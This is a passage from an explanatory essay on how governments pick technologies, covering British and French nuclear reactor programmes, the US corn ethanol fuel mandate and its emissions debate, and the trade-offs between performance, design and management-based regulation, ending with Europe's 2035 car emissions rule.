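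Even so, the government was slow to correct its choice. Arthur Hawkins, the head of the Generating Board, called the choice of the AGR "an economic catastrophe we must not repeat" in 1972, according to the article *Why British nuclear flopped*. The government abandoned the AGR for a time in 1974, but it chose another British design, cooled by ordinary water and moderated by heavy water, and dropped that one within four years.

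### France changes course

France's first power reactors also used natural uranium, graphite and gas. The French atomic energy commission had developed them, and they did not depend on enriched uranium from the United States. The state electricity company, Électricité de France (EDF), thought light-water reactors would be cheaper. President Charles de Gaulle supported the national design, but he resigned in April 1969. His successor's government agreed to switch to light-water reactors that November.

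The French firm Framatome built PWRs under licence from the American company Westinghouse. After oil prices rose in 1973, the government approved a very large programme, and EDF ordered many reactors of the same design at a time. EDF eventually built 34 of about 900 megawatts, 20 of 1,300 and 4 of 1,450.

Grubler (2010), in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, estimated that the construction cost per kilowatt, after inflation, rose about 3.5 times between the reactors of 1974 and those built after 1990. Economists had expected each reactor in a series to be cheaper than the last, as workers and suppliers gained experience, and Grubler called the increase "negative learning". He also found that operating costs had stayed remarkably flat.

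Grubler had to reconstruct the costs from other public records. In 2012 the French national audit office, the Cour des comptes, published construction costs for each pair of reactors. Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque used these figures in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* and concluded that earlier studies had overestimated how much costs had risen. Larger reactors cost more per kilowatt, but costs fell as EDF built more reactors of the same size and type.

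The auditors' figures show both effects. At 2010 prices, Fessenheim, the first station in the programme, cost about €1,070 per kilowatt. Chooz B, the first station with the largest reactors, cost nearly twice as much, at €2,060. EDF then built the same type of reactor at Civaux for €1,370, a third less than at Chooz. If EDF had gone on building the 900-megawatt model, it might have avoided much of the increase, though later safety requirements would have raised the cost of any model.

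Henderson's estimate of £132 per kilowatt comes to roughly €1,200 to €1,450 at 2010 prices, depending on the price index, which is within the range that EDF actually paid. His estimate was therefore not impossibly low, though Britain might not have built as efficiently as France.

France's willingness to drop its national design probably contributed a good deal to its success. In both countries, the electricity company was attracted to light-water reactors, while the atomic agency defended gas-cooled ones. The French company prevailed when France had only a few gas-cooled reactors, and it could then use experience that American customers had already paid for. The French atomic energy commission kept its work on nuclear fuel and fast reactors, which may have made the decision easier to accept.

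The change of design explains only part of the outcome, because France also ordered dozens of similar reactors from one manufacturer. Britain never ordered AGRs that way. Torness, one of its last two AGR stations, took eight years to build, the same as Sizewell B. In 1980 Torness was expected to cost £1.1 billion, or about £1.7 billion at 1987 prices, which was no more than Sizewell B's cost. A long series of identical AGRs might have gone much better than the first five stations, but it would have been a huge risk because no other country was building the design.

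### Why most of the world uses light water

France may have been right to join the majority in adopting light-water reactors in 1969, even if the majority had chosen badly. In *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan argued that light water became dominant before anyone could compare it properly with gas-cooled and heavy-water reactors.

In Cowan's account, the US Navy gave light-water reactors their start. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor programme, wanted a compact power source for submarines and chose a light-water design, the pressurised-water reactor (PWR). When President Eisenhower promised civilian nuclear power in 1953, adapting this reactor was the quickest way to provide it. The first American nuclear power station, Shippingport, opened in 1957 with essentially a naval reactor. American subsidies then helped to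 sell light-water reactors in Europe, and in the mid-1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold complete stations at fixed prices that lost them money. Each sale gave builders and operators more experience, which made the next buyer more likely to choose the same type. This process follows Arthur's model of competing technologies, with the US Navy and government as the first buyers.

The early support was large. The US Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) reports that the Atomic Energy Commission accounted for about 20 per cent of federal research spending just after the war and 10 per cent by the early 1960s. Power reactors took around 40 per cent of the Commission's share on average, which implies 4 to 8 per cent of all federal research spending. The study estimates that a law limiting the industry's liability for accidents has been worth at least as much again, though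 this estimate is highly uncertain.

Britain's history is awkward for Cowan's argument. Its gas-cooled station at Calder Hall opened a year before Shippingport, and in the 1950s Britain had the largest nuclear power programme in the world. If an early lead were enough, gas-cooled reactors might have won. The United States also paid for experiments with several other types, including reactors cooled by gas and by liquid sodium, but American utilities had mostly poor results with them. Defenders of light water can also argue that a compact core needs less material for the same output, and that EDF preferred light water even though the French government had developed a rival.

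This evidence shows that light-water reactors were a sensible purchase by the late 1960s, but not that gas-cooled or heavy-water reactors would have been worse after the same amount of spending and practice. Canada's heavy-water reactors, which run on natural uranium, found buyers at home and abroad with much less support than light water received. Cowan's claim that the comparison came too late is therefore better supported than the conclusion some readers draw from it, that the world chose the wrong reactor.

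### A submarine reactor on land

Rickover's choice also affected safety. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because the radioactive material in its fuel continues to decay. In a power reactor that makes 3,000 megawatts of heat, this decay heat is about 200 megawatts at first and around 15 megawatts a day later. The compact core that suits a submarine has little material to absorb this heat. If the cooling water escapes or stops flowing, the fuel can melt within hours.

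This happened at Three Mile Island, where nobody died but the reactor was ruined, and at Fukushima in Japan in 2011. At Fukushima the metal around the fuel also reacted with steam and produced hydrogen, which exploded. Designers had added emergency cooling systems and strong containment buildings to civilian reactors, which made them safer but more expensive. Buyers comparing prices in the early 1960s could not see most of that later cost.

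An AGR gives its operators more time to act, because its large mass of graphite heats up slowly and its gas cannot boil away. Alan Cottrell, the British government's chief scientific adviser in the early 1970s, opposed the PWR on safety grounds. But gas-cooled reactors have their own dangers. Fuel melted in a French one at Saint-Laurent in October 1969, a few weeks before the French government abandoned the type. Graphite can crack with age, which has limited the working lives of the AGRs. No AGR has had an accident like Fukushima, but Britain built only 14 commercial AGRs, too few to show how rare such an accident would be.

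If governments had chosen civilian reactors for their behaviour in an accident, they would have given more weight to a slow rise in temperature. It is less clear which type they would have chosen, because nobody had tested a large reactor of any type under accident conditions.

### Britain's small modular reactors

Britain recently held another reactor competition, for small modular reactors, which manufacturers plan to build largely in factories. In October 2023 the government shortlisted the six designs it considered most able to supply power by the mid-2030s. All six were light-water reactors. The deadline favoured technology that regulators and suppliers already knew. The government funded research on gas-cooled reactors separately.

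Rolls-Royce SMR won in June 2025 with a PWR of about 470 megawatts. The Construction Index's *Anglesey to get first small modular reactors* reports plans for three at Wylfa in Wales, which has room for up to eight. The American ambassador complained that cheaper, faster and already approved options existed. He had in mind the interests of Westinghouse, an American firm that had hoped to build a large reactor there, but it is true that nobody has yet built the Rolls-Royce design.

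The government is taking a smaller technical risk than it did in 1965, because many countries run PWRs and Rolls-Royce has made them for British submarines since Rickover offered Britain the technology in 1958. It is also committing in stages. In April 2026 the state company Great British Energy – Nuclear signed a contract for design work, and Business News Wales' *Landmark Agreement Secures Next Step for Small Modular Reactors at Wylfa* notes that the final investment decision is still to come. The state has set aside £2.6 billion for the contract and the wider programme. Power Progress' *Rolls-Royce SMR to receive major financial backing from UK wealth fund* (2026) reports up to £600 million more from the National Wealth Fund.

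The project will become harder to cancel even before that final decision, which is not expected until early in the next decade, according to Finance.ua's *Rolls-Royce живитиме 3 млн будинків трьома ядерними реакторами*. Mansfield (2026), in *£1.1bn works package lined up as Wylfa nuclear plans gather pace*, reports that Great British Energy – Nuclear plans to start preparing the site in June 2028, at a cost of £730 million to £1.1 billion. Siemens Energy will make turbine parts for the three reactors in Newcastle, according to World Nuclear News' *Siemens Energy to produce Rolls-Royce SMR turbines in the UK* (2026). By the time ministers decide whether to build, cancelling may mean giving up a cleared site, a British supply chain and several thousand expected jobs.

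## Corn ethanol in American petrol

A reactor programme gains defenders as it acquires sites, suppliers and jobs. American government support for corn ethanol has gained defenders across a whole farming region over several decades.

Ethanol is an alcohol that can fuel car engines. American producers make nearly all of theirs by fermenting the starch in corn, and most American petrol now contains about 10 per cent ethanol. In the 1990s ethanol competed with the additive MTBE as a source of oxygen in petrol. Later, when federal law began to require renewable fuel, corn ethanol's rivals were ethanol from sugar cane and ethanol from cellulose, the tough material in stalks, grass and wood.

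### Ethanol against MTBE

In 1990 Congress required petrol in the smoggiest cities to contain at least 2 per cent oxygen by weight, to help it burn more completely. From 1995 refiners could comply by adding about 11 per cent MTBE, which they made from natural gas and refinery by-products, or about 6 per cent ethanol. Outside the Midwest most chose MTBE, because they could mix it in at the refinery and send the petrol through ordinary pipelines. Ethanol picks up water in pipelines, so it had to travel separately. It also makes petrol evaporate more easily, which adds to smog.

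In 1994 the EPA tried to reserve 30 per cent of this market for renewable additives, which in practice meant ethanol. Opponents nearly blocked the rule in the Senate, but Vice-President Al Gore cast the deciding vote to save it. A federal appeals court struck it down the next year because Congress had not given the agency that power.

MTBE lost anyway because it contaminated drinking water, a danger that had counted for little in the choice. It dissolves easily in water and breaks down slowly, so it spread far from leaking petrol tanks. In 1996 Santa Monica shut wells that had supplied about half its drinking water. California announced a ban in 1999 and asked the EPA for permission to sell petrol without an oxygen additive. The EPA refused in 2001, so Californian refiners that gave up MTBE had to buy ethanol. Congress dropped the oxygen rule in 2005, but the same law created a new requirement,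 the Renewable Fuel Standard.

### How the Renewable Fuel Standard works

The standard is a volume quota. The 2005 law required 4 billion gallons of renewable fuel in 2006, rising to 7.5 billion in 2012. In 2007 Congress raised the target to 36 billion gallons by 2022 and set up four categories of fuel, each with a minimum cut in greenhouse gas emissions compared with petrol or diesel.

| Category | Minimum saving | Typical fuel |
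|---|---|---|
| Renewable fuel | 20% | Corn ethanol |
| Advanced biofuel | 50% | Sugar-cane ethanol |
| Biomass-based diesel | 50% | Diesel from soybean oil |
| Cellulosic biofuel | 60% | Ethanol from stalks or grass |

The categories are nested, so a gallon of cellulosic fuel counts towards the cellulosic requirement, the advanced requirement and the total. Ethanol from corn starch counts only towards the total, because the law bars it from the advanced category however clean it is. Corn ethanol can therefore fill whatever remains of the total after the advanced requirement is subtracted. The 2007 schedule set that remainder at 15 billion gallons a year from 2015.

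The 20 per cent threshold does not apply to plants that were already running or under construction when the 2007 law passed. Most corn ethanol comes from these plants, so the threshold has had little effect on it.

Sugar-cane ethanol qualifies as an advanced biofuel, since the EPA estimated in 2010 that it cuts greenhouse-gas emissions by 61 per cent compared with petrol. Most of it comes from Brazil, and until the end of 2011 the United States charged a tariff of 54 cents a gallon on imported ethanol. Even without the tariff, the mandate leaves little room for it. The volumes in the EPA's *Final Renewable Fuel Standards for 2026 and 2027* (2026) leave only 0.67 billion gallons of the advanced requirement for 2026 after the cellulosic and diesel minimums, and soybean diesel can compete for those gallons too.

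Refiners and importers use tradable credits to prove compliance. A gallon of ethanol earns one credit, and a gallon of biodiesel, which holds more energy, earns 1.5. A firm that blends more than required can sell its spare credits.

Suppose a refiner sells 650 million gallons of petrol and 350 million gallons of diesel in 2026, before adding any renewable fuel. Rigzone's *EPA Adopts New RFS, Leaves Out Renewable Power* gives the required percentages as 0.79 for cellulosic fuel, 5.24 for biomass-based diesel, 6.42 for all advanced fuel and 15.5 for the total. The refiner needs these credits:

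| Requirement | Credits needed (millions) | How the refiner can get them |
|---|---|---|
| Cellulosic biofuel | 7.9 | Cellulosic fuel only |
| Biomass-based diesel | 52.4 | About 35 million gallons of biodiesel |
| Advanced biofuel | 64.2 | The 60.3 million above, plus 3.9 million from any advanced fuel |
| All renewable fuel | 155.0 | The 64.2 million above, plus 90.8 million from any renewable fuel |

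If the refiner sells all its petrol with 10 per cent ethanol, it uses 72.2 million gallons of ethanol and earns one credit for each gallon. It is still 18.6 million credits short of the total. It can make up the shortfall by selling petrol with more ethanol, blending extra biodiesel or buying credits, which would cost $18.6 million at $1 each. A refiner that sells its fuel unblended has to buy all 155 million credits.

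The whole country has the same problem, known as the blend wall. In the preamble to its final rule, *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2026), EPA concedes that corn ethanol and similar fuels will probably fall short of 15 billion gallons in both 2026 and 2027. It expects additional advanced fuel, mainly diesel, to make up the difference.

### The missing cellulosic fuel

Congress expected most of the growth after 2015 to come from cellulosic fuel. The following figures are in billions of gallons, adjusted for energy content:

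| | 2007 target for 2022 | Final requirement for 2022 | Final requirement for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cellulosic biofuel | 16 | 0.63 | 1.36 |
| All advanced biofuel | 21 | 5.63 | 11.10 |
| Remainder, open to corn ethanol | 15 | 15 | 15.71 |
| Total | 36 | 20.63 | 26.81 |

When Congress set the target, no company was making cellulosic ethanol on a commercial scale. The sugars in stalks and wood are much harder to extract than those in corn starch, and the raw material is bulky and awkward to collect. Three large plants opened in Iowa and Kansas in 2014 and 2015, with a total planned capacity of about 75 million gallons a year, compared with a 2015 target of 3 billion. By 2020 all three had stopped commercial production.

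Most of the fuel now counted as cellulosic is compressed or liquefied gas from sources such as landfills, which the EPA has accepted on a large scale since 2014. It runs lorries and buses built for natural gas, so the number of these vehicles limits its use. In 2025 supplies were about 1.21 billion gallons, less than a tenth of the original target for 2022.

### Did corn ethanol reduce emissions?

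Corn absorbs carbon dioxide as it grows, but farmers burn fuel and spread fertiliser to grow it, and may plough up grassland to plant it. Lark, Hendricks and colleagues (2022), in *Environmental outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard*, estimated how much American land the 2007 expansion affected. They compared actual farming between 2008 and 2016 with a model of what farmers would have done under the 2005 law alone. The two cases differed by 5.5 billion gallons of ethanol a year.

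They first estimated how much this demand raised crop prices. They then used data on 3.6 million fields and a federal survey of land use to estimate how farmers responded, and finally estimated how much pollution resulted.

| Effect of the 2007 expansion | Estimate | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Corn price | 31% higher | 5% to 70% |
| Area planted with corn | 2.8 million hectares more (8.7%) | 2.4 to 3.1 million |
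| Total cropland | 2.1 million hectares more (2.4%) | 1.8 to 2.5 million |
| Carbon dioxide released, or not absorbed, because of the extra cropland | 398 million tonnes | 313 to 482 million |

Nitrate leaching from farmland also rose by about 5 per cent.

Ploughing grassland releases carbon over a limited period, so Lark and colleagues spread the 398 million tonnes over 30 years of extra ethanol production, which gave 29.7 grams for each megajoule of energy in the fuel. Nitrous oxide from the additional fertiliser raised the figure to 38.7 grams. In 2010 the EPA had forecast that corn ethanol's total emissions in 2022 would be 73.2 grams, against 93.1 for petrol. Replacing the EPA's land estimate with the new one raised ethanol's total to 115.7 grams, 24 per cent more than petrol.

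The ranges for land and carbon are too narrow because they leave out the uncertainty about prices. If the price of corn had risen by only 5 per cent and the other effects had shrunk in proportion, ethanol's estimated carbon emissions would have been about 10 per cent lower than petrol's.

The main dispute is about soil. Taheripour, Mueller and colleagues (2022), in *Comments on “Environmental Outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard”*, examined aerial and satellite images of two counties and found that many fields counted as new cropland had probably lain idle for less than ten years. Such land has had little time to store carbon, so they argued that the study may have overstated soil losses by a factor of two to eight. Two of the seven critics work at Argonne National Laboratory, whose ethanol model gives much lower emissions.

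Most of the converted land had been in the Conservation Reserve Program, which pays farmers to keep fields under grass or other lasting cover for 10 to 15 years at a time. The US Department of Agriculture's *Review of Recent PNAS Publication on GHG Impacts of Corn Ethanol* (2022) calculates that each acre would have had to absorb 4.85 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year for 15 years to lose as much carbon as Lark and colleagues estimated. The department's own figure is about 0.4 tonnes a year.

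Lark and colleagues answered in *Reply to Taheripour et al* (2022) that they had taken the amount of converted land from the federal survey, which identifies pasture and conservation land, rather than from satellite images. They added that their soil model drew on many grasslands that farmers had once ploughed, and that over a third of conservation land had been through at least two contracts. They also objected to the rival models' category of cropland-pasture, land that alternates between crops and grazing. In Argonne's model, ploughing such land adds carbon to the soil, which contradicts nearly all field measurements.

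Falconi, Kazemiparkouhi and colleagues (2022), in *Inconsistencies in domestic land use change study*, also objected to the model's prices, noting that without the 2007 law its corn price would have been below the cost of production in 8 of 11 years. *Reply to Falconi et al* (2022) counters that the price always covered operating costs, which farmers consider when they plant. The reply also shows that the original study's price and land effects lie within the range of earlier work. Its emissions estimate differs from earlier ones mainly because of the carbon lost per hectare.

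The table below shows how the EPA's forecast changes under different assumptions about American land. The third row combines Lark and colleagues' figures for area and nitrous oxide with USDA's rate of carbon storage over 15 years.

| Assumption about American land | Ethanol (grams per megajoule) | Compared with petrol |
|---|---|---|
| The EPA's 2010 forecast | 73.2 | 21% lower |
| No effect at all | 77.0 | 17% lower |
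| USDA's soil figure | 88.4 | 5% lower |
| Lark and colleagues | 115.7 | 24% higher |

The EPA's forecast passed the 20 per cent threshold only because its model predicted that changes on American farmland would slightly reduce emissions. But all four rows include the agency's estimate of 30 grams for land cleared abroad, which may be too high. Argonne estimates about 5 grams for land cleared abroad and puts ethanol's total emissions 42 per cent below petrol's. Adding Lark and colleagues' land estimate to Argonne's total still leaves it 3 per cent below petrol's.

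USDA's check is a good reason to think the 24 per cent figure is too high. But USDA's rate also comes from a model, and both sides acknowledge that few people have measured soil carbon on conservation land before and after ploughing. Congress required a greenhouse saving in 2007, and 15 years later nobody had the measurements to show whether corn ethanol achieved it.

### Plants, farms and votes

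American petrol still contains corn ethanol, although the evidence that it benefits the climate is weak. A phone standard persists partly because each user needs the others to keep using it, but a fuel quota can also persist because the people who would lose from a change are organised and vote.

Many of them live near an ethanol plant. The head of one in Kansas told Kim, in *Lawmakers debate year-round sales of E15 as gas prices remain high*, that 95 per cent of the area's corn used to go to poultry farms in southern Missouri but now stays in the area. In NPR Illinois' *Sorensen pushes for expanded E15 use to lower gas prices, assist farmers* (2026), an Illinois corn growers' representative estimates that wider use of ethanol could raise the corn price by up to 30 cents a bushel, worth $30,000 a year to a 1,000-acre farm. His forecast is optimistic because it depends on another 2 billion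 bushels of demand. At 2.8 gallons of ethanol a bushel, most American drivers would have to switch to a 15 per cent blend to use that much corn.

Higher farm income also raises the price of land. An extra $30 an acre each year is worth $750 an acre to a buyer who wants a 4 per cent return. Someone who buys at the higher price makes no unusual profit from the quota but would lose $750 an acre if it ended, so they have to defend the policy even though the original owner kept the gain. The economist Gordon Tullock called this the transitional gains trap in 1975.

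In *Some Inconvenient Truths About Climate Change Policy*, Holland, Hughes, Knittel and Parker (2015) simulated the fuel standard and found that most counties lost a little, while a small share gained a great deal, up to $6,800 per person a year. They also studied the House vote on a 2009 bill that would have capped greenhouse emissions and weakened the standard. Members whose districts gained more from the standard were less likely to vote for the bill, even after allowing for what their districts would gain from the cap. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that the fuel standard had created opponents of the cap, a cheaper climate policy.

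The Senate gives these interests extra weight. Iowa, Nebraska and the two Dakotas have about 2 per cent of the American population and 8 per cent of the senators. Iowa, the largest corn producer, also held the first presidential contest for decades. In 2010 Gore admitted that he had supported corn ethanol partly because he was fond of Iowa's farmers and about to run for president. Still, Ted Cruz won Iowa's Republican contest in 2016 while proposing to phase out the standard, so candidates may have overestimated the political risk of opposing it.

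Oil refiners have organised too. The law lets small refineries ask for an exemption if the quota causes them particular hardship. BIC Magazine's *EPA proposes full reallocation of refinery biofuel exemptions* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the EPA excused 29 refineries from supplying 1.76 billion credits for 2025. Shortly before the November elections, the agency proposed to make other refiners supply the whole amount later. That would satisfy the small refineries and most of the farm lobby at the larger refiners' expense.

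Cellulosic producers had no comparable support. There were only a handful, and several went bankrupt. The law also required the EPA to cut the cellulosic requirement whenever it expected production to fall short, and in 2013 an appeals court ruled that the agency could not set an optimistic figure to encourage the industry, so the quota followed production instead of forcing it. By contrast, when the EPA cut the share open to corn ethanol for 2016, ethanol groups sued and won, and the agency later added 500 million gallons to make up for the cut.

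In *Policy Shocks and Market-Based Regulations* (2018), Lade, Lin Lawell and Smith studied three events in 2013 that led traders to expect lower quotas. They estimated that the events reduced the value of the mandate by about $7 billion, and that advanced biofuel firms bore much of the loss.

### The case for ethanol in 2026

Some of ethanol's advantages have nothing to do with climate change. Its high octane rating lets refiners start with cheaper petrol and still sell fuel that doesn't make engines knock. This would keep a good deal of ethanol in American petrol even without a quota. Lark and colleagues themselves think lowering the quota might change little, because the plants and markets now exist.

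Supporters also point to energy security and rural income. According to Rigzone, the EPA estimates that the new quotas could cut oil imports by about 300,000 barrels a day, roughly 1.5 per cent of American consumption, and bring rural economies over $10 billion. The EPA was promoting its own rule when it gave these estimates, and livestock farmers, who buy corn as feed, bear part of the cost. President Trump announced the quotas at a White House celebration of agriculture (EPA, 2026). They are the highest in the programme's history, at 26.81 billion gallons for 2026 and 27.02 billion for 2027. American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers, a refiners' trade group, has challenged them in court (*Petition for Review*, 2026).

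The ethanol industry's main demand is permission to sell E15, petrol with 15 per cent ethanol, all year. In most states, stations cannot normally sell it in summer because Congress exempted only 10 per cent blends from the limits on evaporation. The EPA waived the restriction for the summer of 2026. Wallace, in *Oil and ethanol producers unite in push for year-round E15*, cites a trade group's figure that E15 costs about 30 cents a gallon less than regular petrol, which averaged $3.87. Ethanol contains about a third less energy than petrol, so lower mileage would offset about 7 cents of that saving.

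In May 2026 the House voted 218 to 203 to pass a bill allowing year-round sales of E15. To win over the large oil companies, ethanol producers had agreed to limit exemptions for small refineries. In September the Senate Agriculture Committee voted 12 to 11 to approve a farm bill that included E15, according to AgWired's *Farm Bill with E15 Reported Out of Senate Ag Committee* (2026). Congress had not passed either measure by 3 December, when AgWired's *Ethanol Stakeholders Push Congress for E15* (2026) described a letter from 2,700 farmers and other supporters urging it to act.

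Since 2025, producers have also been able to claim a clean fuel tax credit worth up to $1 a gallon. The credit grows as a fuel's emissions fall below 50 kilograms of carbon dioxide per million British thermal units. In 2025 Congress extended it to the end of 2029 and told officials to leave out emissions from indirect land-use change. According to Argonne figures quoted by Lark and colleagues, average corn ethanol emits 56.6 kilograms with land-use emissions included and 48.8 without them.

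## Requiring a result or requiring a design

The Renewable Fuel Standard requires refiners to supply a set amount of each kind of fuel. Congress could instead have limited the greenhouse gas emissions from each unit of energy and let refiners work out how to comply, as California has done since 2011. Economists usually prefer that kind of rule, because a firm knows more about its own costs than the government does.

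### The saving from a free choice of means

Suppose two firms must each cut their pollution by 10 units, either by fitting a filter or by switching to a cleaner fuel. Firm A has an old building where a filter is awkward to install. Firm B is far from any supply of the cleaner fuel.

| Rule | Cost to firm A | Cost to firm B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone must fit a filter | 100 | 60 | 160 |
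| Everyone must switch fuel | 40 | 120 | 160 |
| Everyone must cut 10 units | 40 (fuel) | 60 (filter) | 100 |

All three rules remove 20 units, but the performance standard costs 60 less than either design mandate. A regulator who knew both firms' costs could save as much by giving each firm a separate order, but firms have good reason to exaggerate their costs. If somebody later invents a method that costs 30, both firms can adopt it at once under the performance standard, while under a design mandate they would have to get the rule changed first.

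A performance standard is not always the cheapest rule. If firm A could cut another 10 units at the same price, it could make the whole reduction for 80, and firm B would pay it to do so. Tradable permits allow that bargain, which a fixed limit for each firm prevents. A performance standard can also cost more to enforce, because an inspector can see a filter in a minute but needs instruments and time to measure pollution. If measuring adds more than 30 per firm, the standard costs more than requiring the filter.

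Many rules mix the two approaches. *Performance-Based Regulation*, by Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, treats them as the ends of a spectrum of how much discretion a firm keeps. A rule can also leave firms less choice than its wording suggests. The exhaust limits of the 1970s named no device, but they still led nearly every carmaker to the same catalyst.

### Measuring the right thing

A performance standard works only if regulators can measure the harm, the test resembles ordinary use, and somebody catches violations.

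The National Research Council describes how American regulators tried to meet these conditions for cars in the 2000s. Before selling a model, the manufacturer had to show that the model would still meet the limits after 120,000 miles. It could do this by ageing a catalyst artificially and testing it on a prototype. Later the manufacturer had to test customers' cars at several mileages, without picking out the well-maintained ones. The government could order a recall at the manufacturer's expense.

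Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests because their software detected the test, from signs such as a steering wheel that never turned, and ran the emission controls fully only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by driving cars fitted with portable instruments. A firm that is free to choose how it passes a test can choose a method that works only during the test. Requiring a particular design would not have helped much either, because the cars had the necessary equipment and the software turned it down.

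Regulators have since moved more of their checks onto the road. Europe added road tests for new models in 2017. Its Euro 7 rules began to apply to new models on 29 November 2026, and Fakti.bg's *What Will Change for Cars from November 29, 2026* reports that a digital record for each vehicle will store on-board data on its actual fuel use and carbon dioxide emissions. A few days later European negotiators provisionally agreed on new inspection rules, announced in the Council of the EU's *Roadworthiness package* (2026). HuffPost Greece's *ΕΕ* reports that inspectors will have to measure nitrogen oxides and particles after a five-year adjustment period, and that governments may use roadside sensors to find dirty vehicles. The sensors may prevent cheating better than the inspections, since software could be programmed to recognise an inspection too.

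### Rules about management

Some harms are too rare or too delayed to measure in time. A cannery may go years without poisoning anyone and then poison hundreds of people in a week. Testing a few cans a day would probably miss the bad batch. Canneries also differ too much for one design to suit them all.

A regulator can instead require the firm to study its own hazards, write a plan for controlling them and keep records. The cannery would identify the step at which bacteria could survive, set a minimum temperature and time for it, and log every batch. Coglianese and Nash (2006) observe in *Management-Based Strategies* that earlier policy had treated the inside of the firm as a black box. *Management-Based Regulation* finds such rules in food safety, Australian workplaces, American mines and British railways, and notes that they seem to have arisen independently.

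Under these rules, an inspector can easily see whether a firm has a plan but not whether the plan works, and a careless firm can produce excellent paperwork. The rules are therefore most useful where nobody has a good measure of the harm, which may be true of some AI systems.

### Neutrality in law

Trade lawyers also prefer performance standards, because design rules can keep out imports that work equally well. A rule that fire doors must be made of oak, for example, shuts out a foreign steel door that resists fire just as well. Article 2.8 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, in force since 1995, therefore requires governments, "wherever appropriate", to write product rules "in terms of performance rather than design or descriptive characteristics".

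In the United States, President Clinton's Executive Order 12866 of 1993 told agencies, "to the extent feasible", to specify performance objectives rather than how to meet them. White House guidance in 2003 called performance standards generally superior to design standards. The order gives nobody a right to sue and does not bind Congress, which could still pass laws setting separate quotas for particular fuels.

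The European Union's 2002 telecommunications framework made technology neutrality an explicit aim. National regulators had to take "the utmost account" of the desirability of neutral rules, but the preamble still let governments promote particular services, such as digital television. The 900 MHz band remained reserved for GSM for another seven years. All three texts allow a government to choose a variant if it can give a reason.

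### The case for supporting an immature variant

In *The elusive quest for technology-neutral policies*, Azar and Sandén (2011) argue that neutrality cannot and should not be the main guiding principle of climate policy. The problem is that a neutral rule favours whatever technology is cheapest today.

Suppose clean electricity costs 60 per megawatt-hour from variant A and 300 from variant B. Under a neutral quota, everybody buys A. But B's cost falls by 20 per cent each time its total output doubles. B becomes cheaper than A after a little over seven doublings, when its total output is about 150 times the starting level. No firm wants to pay for the expensive early units, because its rivals would learn from them too.

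Lehmann and Söderholm (2016) study this spillover of knowledge alongside investors' reluctance to take risks and path dependence that favours the dominant energy sources. *Innovation policy directing technical change power sector* adds that research on dirty technologies is more profitable because engineers already know more about them. It cites work in which the best remedy combines a pollution tax with subsidies for clean research, so one can argue for specific support and still keep the neutral tax.

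Subsidising B requires a forecast of how fast its cost will fall. If the cost fell by only 10 per cent with each doubling of output, output would have to grow about 40,000-fold before B caught up, and the subsidy would almost certainly be wasted.

German solar power is the best-known test. From 2000 Germany guaranteed producers of renewable electricity a fixed price for 20 years, called a feed-in tariff, which was set separately for each technology. In 2004 solar producers received an average of 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, and onshore wind producers received 9. If the power they replaced cost 5 cents and emitted 0.65 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide cost about €700 with solar and €60 with wind.

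Lehmann and Söderholm's *Technology-neutral or Technology-specific* summarises the cost-based reply as a complaint that technology-specific subsidies make climate targets needlessly expensive. This reply became stronger in 2005, when the European Union capped emissions from power stations. Under a fixed cap, additional German solar power at first only left more permits for others to use.

Defenders of the tariffs point out that solar panel prices fell by roughly 90 per cent in the decade after 2010, a year in which Germany installed about two-fifths of the world's new panels. German demand helped manufacturers expand, but so did Chinese investment, cheaper silicon and subsidies in other countries. The tariffs probably made solar power cheap sooner, though nobody can say by how many years. German electricity customers paid much of the cost, while most of the people who now benefit live elsewhere.

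The same German law also supported other technologies, with less success. Between 2004 and 2011 the average payment for solar power fell from 51 to 40 cents, but the payment rose from 10 to 19 cents for biomass and from 15 to 21 for geothermal power. Lawmakers set these payments, so they can differ from costs. Still, a fair assessment of specific support has to include the variants that stayed expensive.

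Governments also had different aims. Tillväxtanalys' *Means and ends for energy policy* contrasts Sweden, whose policy instruments mostly favoured no particular technology, with Germany, Denmark and Italy, which wanted to create a renewable energy industry. A neutral rule suits Sweden's aim better than Germany's, because in Germany it would have funded mainly wind turbines.

### Europe's 2035 car rule

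In 2023 the European Union required new cars to emit no carbon dioxide from 2035. The European Parliament's *Fit for 55* records a vote of 340 to 279 for the rule. The rule is a performance standard, but it measures emissions at the exhaust pipe, so no car that burns a carbon fuel can pass.

Supporters of synthetic fuel object to where the rule measures emissions. A factory can make petrol from hydrogen and captured carbon dioxide, and burning it releases only the carbon that the factory captured. But making the fuel wastes so much energy that a car running on it needs roughly five times as much electricity per kilometre as a battery car. If that electricity comes from a coal-fired power station, the fuel is dirtier than ordinary petrol.

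In December 2025 the Commission proposed lowering the required cut to 90 per cent and having carmakers compensate for the rest. In October 2026 France and Germany agreed on 90 per cent without compensation. On 4 November the European Parliament's environment committee voted by 48 to 30 to go further. According to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure*, the committee's text requires an 87.5 per cent cut from cars themselves and lets credits for European low-carbon steel bring the total to 95 per cent. Cars that run only on approved renewable or low-carbon fuels would count as zero-emission.

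Massimiliano Salini, who steered the text through the committee, defended it as neutral. "Decarbonisation does not mean imposing one technology," he said, according to Auto Express' *EU votes to backtrack on EV ambitions*. But the text also counts a small electric car built in Europe as 1.4 cars, which favours local industry. Opponents argue in Transport & Environment's *Joint Letter on the Revision of the CO₂ Emission Standards* (2026) that counting combustion cars as clean would make the signal to the market less clear. A simulation in Le Journal de l'Automobile's *Industrie automobile* (2026) suggests that fully electric cars would make up 68 per cent of sales in 2035 under the committee's text.

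Moving the measurement from the exhaust to the fuel is reasonable in principle, since both affect the climate, but it makes enforcement much harder. An engine that burns synthetic petrol can also burn ordinary petrol, which will probably be cheaper, so regulators would need to check what drivers put in the tank for the life of the car.

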